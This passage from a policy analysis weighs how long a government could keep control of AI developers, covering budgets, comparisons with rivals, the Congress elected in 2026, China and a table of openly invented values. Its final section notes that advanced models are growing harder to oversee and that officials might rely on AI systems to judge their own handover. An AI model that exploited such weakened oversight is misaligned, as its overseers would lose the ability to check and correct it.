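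The bank rescues of 2008 are an imperfect guide to how long a state would keep control of an AI developer. A rescued bank mostly needed one large injection of capital, after which it could support itself and the government could sell. An AI developer that keeps training larger models needs new money every few years. This recurring expense would make public ownership hard to sustain and give a finance ministry a strong reason to sell, if private investors had regained their confidence.

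Legal orders strain the budget much less, because investors continue to fund the company while officials direct part of its work, though only as long as they expect a profit. If state direction drove away $40 billion a year of private investment (another invented figure), replacing it would take a fifth of the federal research budget. Fiscal strain would therefore limit how far officials could direct a company, but would do little to end a veto over releases or foreign buyers.

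### Rivals as a yardstick

Inefficiency is more likely to end state control when people can compare a state firm with a private one, and AI currently allows many such comparisons. If the US government directed only Anthropic, customers could compare its models with those of OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies. Schneier and Sanders say that the best models perform much alike, so a company that fell behind would stand out. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore also run public AI laboratories, but these are much smaller than the American companies and would be a poor guide to the cost of frontier research.

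If a government merged the leading AI developers into one secret project, it could leave no comparable domestic developer to judge the project against. Outsiders could still look to foreign models, but officials could dismiss the comparison by claiming that the project had better models it couldn't show. Military users with access to both the secret and foreign models might know otherwise, as British defence officials did at the warhead maker AWE.

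Visible failure also has to put pressure on the firm, and subsidies prevented that at Nigeria's state railway. AI customers can change suppliers faster than freight companies can, so a state-directed developer would probably lose commercial revenue quickly. A developer that depended mainly on secret military contracts might have few customers to lose.

### What the new Congress proposes

Changes of government have often led to privatization, usually when the new ministers gained little from the firms. The Congress elected in November 2026 may have the opposite effect on AI. From January, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues, and most of their proposals would give the state more formal power over developers:

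- Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and compulsory incident reports, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*.
- Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. A separate draft of hers would make developers liable for some of the harm their systems cause.
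- Abdul El-Sayed, a new senator from Michigan, wants an independent technical agency with enforcement powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines.
- Bernie Sanders plans to reintroduce a bill that would suspend advanced AI development until safety rules are in place, permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*).

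The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) describes an attempt to organise the Senate's work on AI. In the House, some incoming committee leaders have reportedly lobbied against a special AI panel because it would take work away from their committees. They are defending their influence even though the government has not yet created any new powers over AI.

None of the four proposals would make the government a shareholder. DeHaven expects the new Congress to investigate the stakes the administration has already bought, so political change may well reduce ownership while increasing regulation. Statutes and agencies would then replace informal influence, which the next president could drop. Higgs ranked statutes and agencies among the stronger tools for making emergency power last.

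Democrats are now 4 votes short of the 60 they need to pass most bills in the Senate. Trump has opposed binding rules on AI, and to override a veto, Democrats would need 11 more votes than they have in the Senate and 31 more in the House, if every member voted. National Law Review points to divisions among Democrats, some of whom prefer a federal charter like a bank's to an agency that approves models. A large AI accident might change these numbers. If Congress did pass a law, the same voting thresholds would make it hard to repeal.

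### Rivalry with China

Foreign competition weakens state control when customers can switch to a foreign supplier. For AI, one way to measure that pressure is how long rivals take to match the leading model's abilities. Schneier and Sanders estimate that Chinese and open-source competitors, whose models anyone can download and run, are only a few months behind. That estimate is rough and depends on which tasks people compare. The actual gap may also be longer if the leading developers keep their best models private, as Anthropic at first did with Mythos.

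If the American lead is four months, turning the government's voluntary 30-day review into a compulsory delay before every release would use up about a quarter of it. A one-year suspension would let rivals catch up and pull ahead if they kept their pace. The Cairo Review warns that even the threat of American intervention makes open-source models, especially Chinese ones, more attractive to foreign customers. Rival airlines put similar pressure on Alitalia, but they needed aircraft and landing slots to compete, whereas a company can try a new AI model in an afternoon.

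Trump uses this rivalry to argue both against controls and for them. PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he did not want to give up the American advantage over China. But in November he threatened "tremendous penalties" for American companies that build data centres abroad, arguing that China would otherwise take them all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). If he carried out the threat, developers would find it harder to escape American control by moving their computers abroad.

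The two positions are consistent if the controls do different things. A delay in releasing a model slows the American company, while a ban on exporting chips is meant to slow its Chinese rivals. Rivalry should therefore weaken controls on development and strengthen both controls on exports and foreign investment and safeguards against the theft of models. It should also prolong control over military versions, because the armed forces would not replace an American model with a Chinese one. This inference rests on cases such as rare earths and British Steel, where governments intervened because they feared depending on foreign suppliers.

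A Chinese breakthrough could persuade Washington to pool the developers' researchers and computers. An agreement with China could also affect state control. Trump said in November that he and President Xi had agreed on "some joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details. If both governments restricted their developers, companies in both countries would lose less ground by complying, but each government might refuse to lift its controls until it could verify what the other was doing.

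### A small stake and a secret programme

We can use the release condition from the first section to compare a 5 per cent stake in a developer with full direction of its research. The table uses invented values, in billions of dollars. In the last two columns, the state has nothing to sell because it pays for a secret research programme inside a company it does not own.

| | Stake, dividends to the Treasury | Stake, dividends to households | Secret programme, developer leading | Secret programme, developer overtaken |
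|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale proceeds | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Upkeep saved | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Political credit | 3 | −3 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total gain from release** | **63** | **57** | **35** | **35** |
| Income forgone | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Influence forgone | 1 | 1 | 40 | 10 |
| Transition risk | 1 | 1 | 30 | 5 |
| **Total loss from release** | **62** | **62** | **70** | **15** |
| Outcome | Sell | Keep | Keep | Release |

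With the small stake, the sale price offsets the lost income, so a little political credit decides whether the government sells. A president who wants to look like a defender of free markets sells. Once households receive the dividends, selling loses votes, so the government keeps the shares even though their financial value has not changed.

The government keeps the secret programme, which costs $30 billion a year, while the developer leads. Officials value their influence over the best available model and fear that relaxing control would let secrets leak. If rivals overtake the developer, its secrets lose most of their value and officials can give up control at little risk. Rapid progress could therefore end state control of a developer that has fallen behind, while strengthening the reasons to control the leader.

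Veto players could change any of these outcomes. Congress could forbid a sale of shares or cut off the programme's funding. If few members knew about the programme, an intelligence committee might be the only body able to stop it, and the committee would get most of its information from the officials in charge.

### If AI systems do the research

These arguments assume that people do most of the research. Common Dreams reports that Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves. Thayer cites an estimate that frontier developers use less than 40 per cent of their computing power to serve users, and says that most of the rest goes into the race towards such self-improvement.

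If AI systems could replace most researchers, the state would lose less when staff left, because a developer's capability would depend mainly on its models and chips. A government can guard those more easily than people's experience. The developer would then be more like a reactor, an expensive asset that stays where it is. The state would still have to pay for new chips, and its costs might rise if each additional automated researcher needed more of them.

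Automation could also leave a state-controlled developer without a close foreign rival to be compared with. Suppose a rival starts four months behind the leader, and automated research then doubles the leader's pace but not the rival's. After a year, the leader has made two years' progress at the old pace and the rival has made one, so the gap has grown from four months to sixteen. If automation doubles the rival's pace too, the gap stays at four months of progress at the old pace, which both can now cover in two months. State control of the leader would be much easier to sustain in the first case, because no competitor would soon make its model obsolete.

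Fewer people would know what a secret programme was doing, so there would be fewer potential whistleblowers. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are already harder to oversee and that their behaviour is getting harder to understand. Officials might come to depend on the AI systems themselves to judge whether a handover was safe. Trahan's proposed audits would give outsiders some information about automated research, but only if Congress applied them to government programmes as well as private ones.
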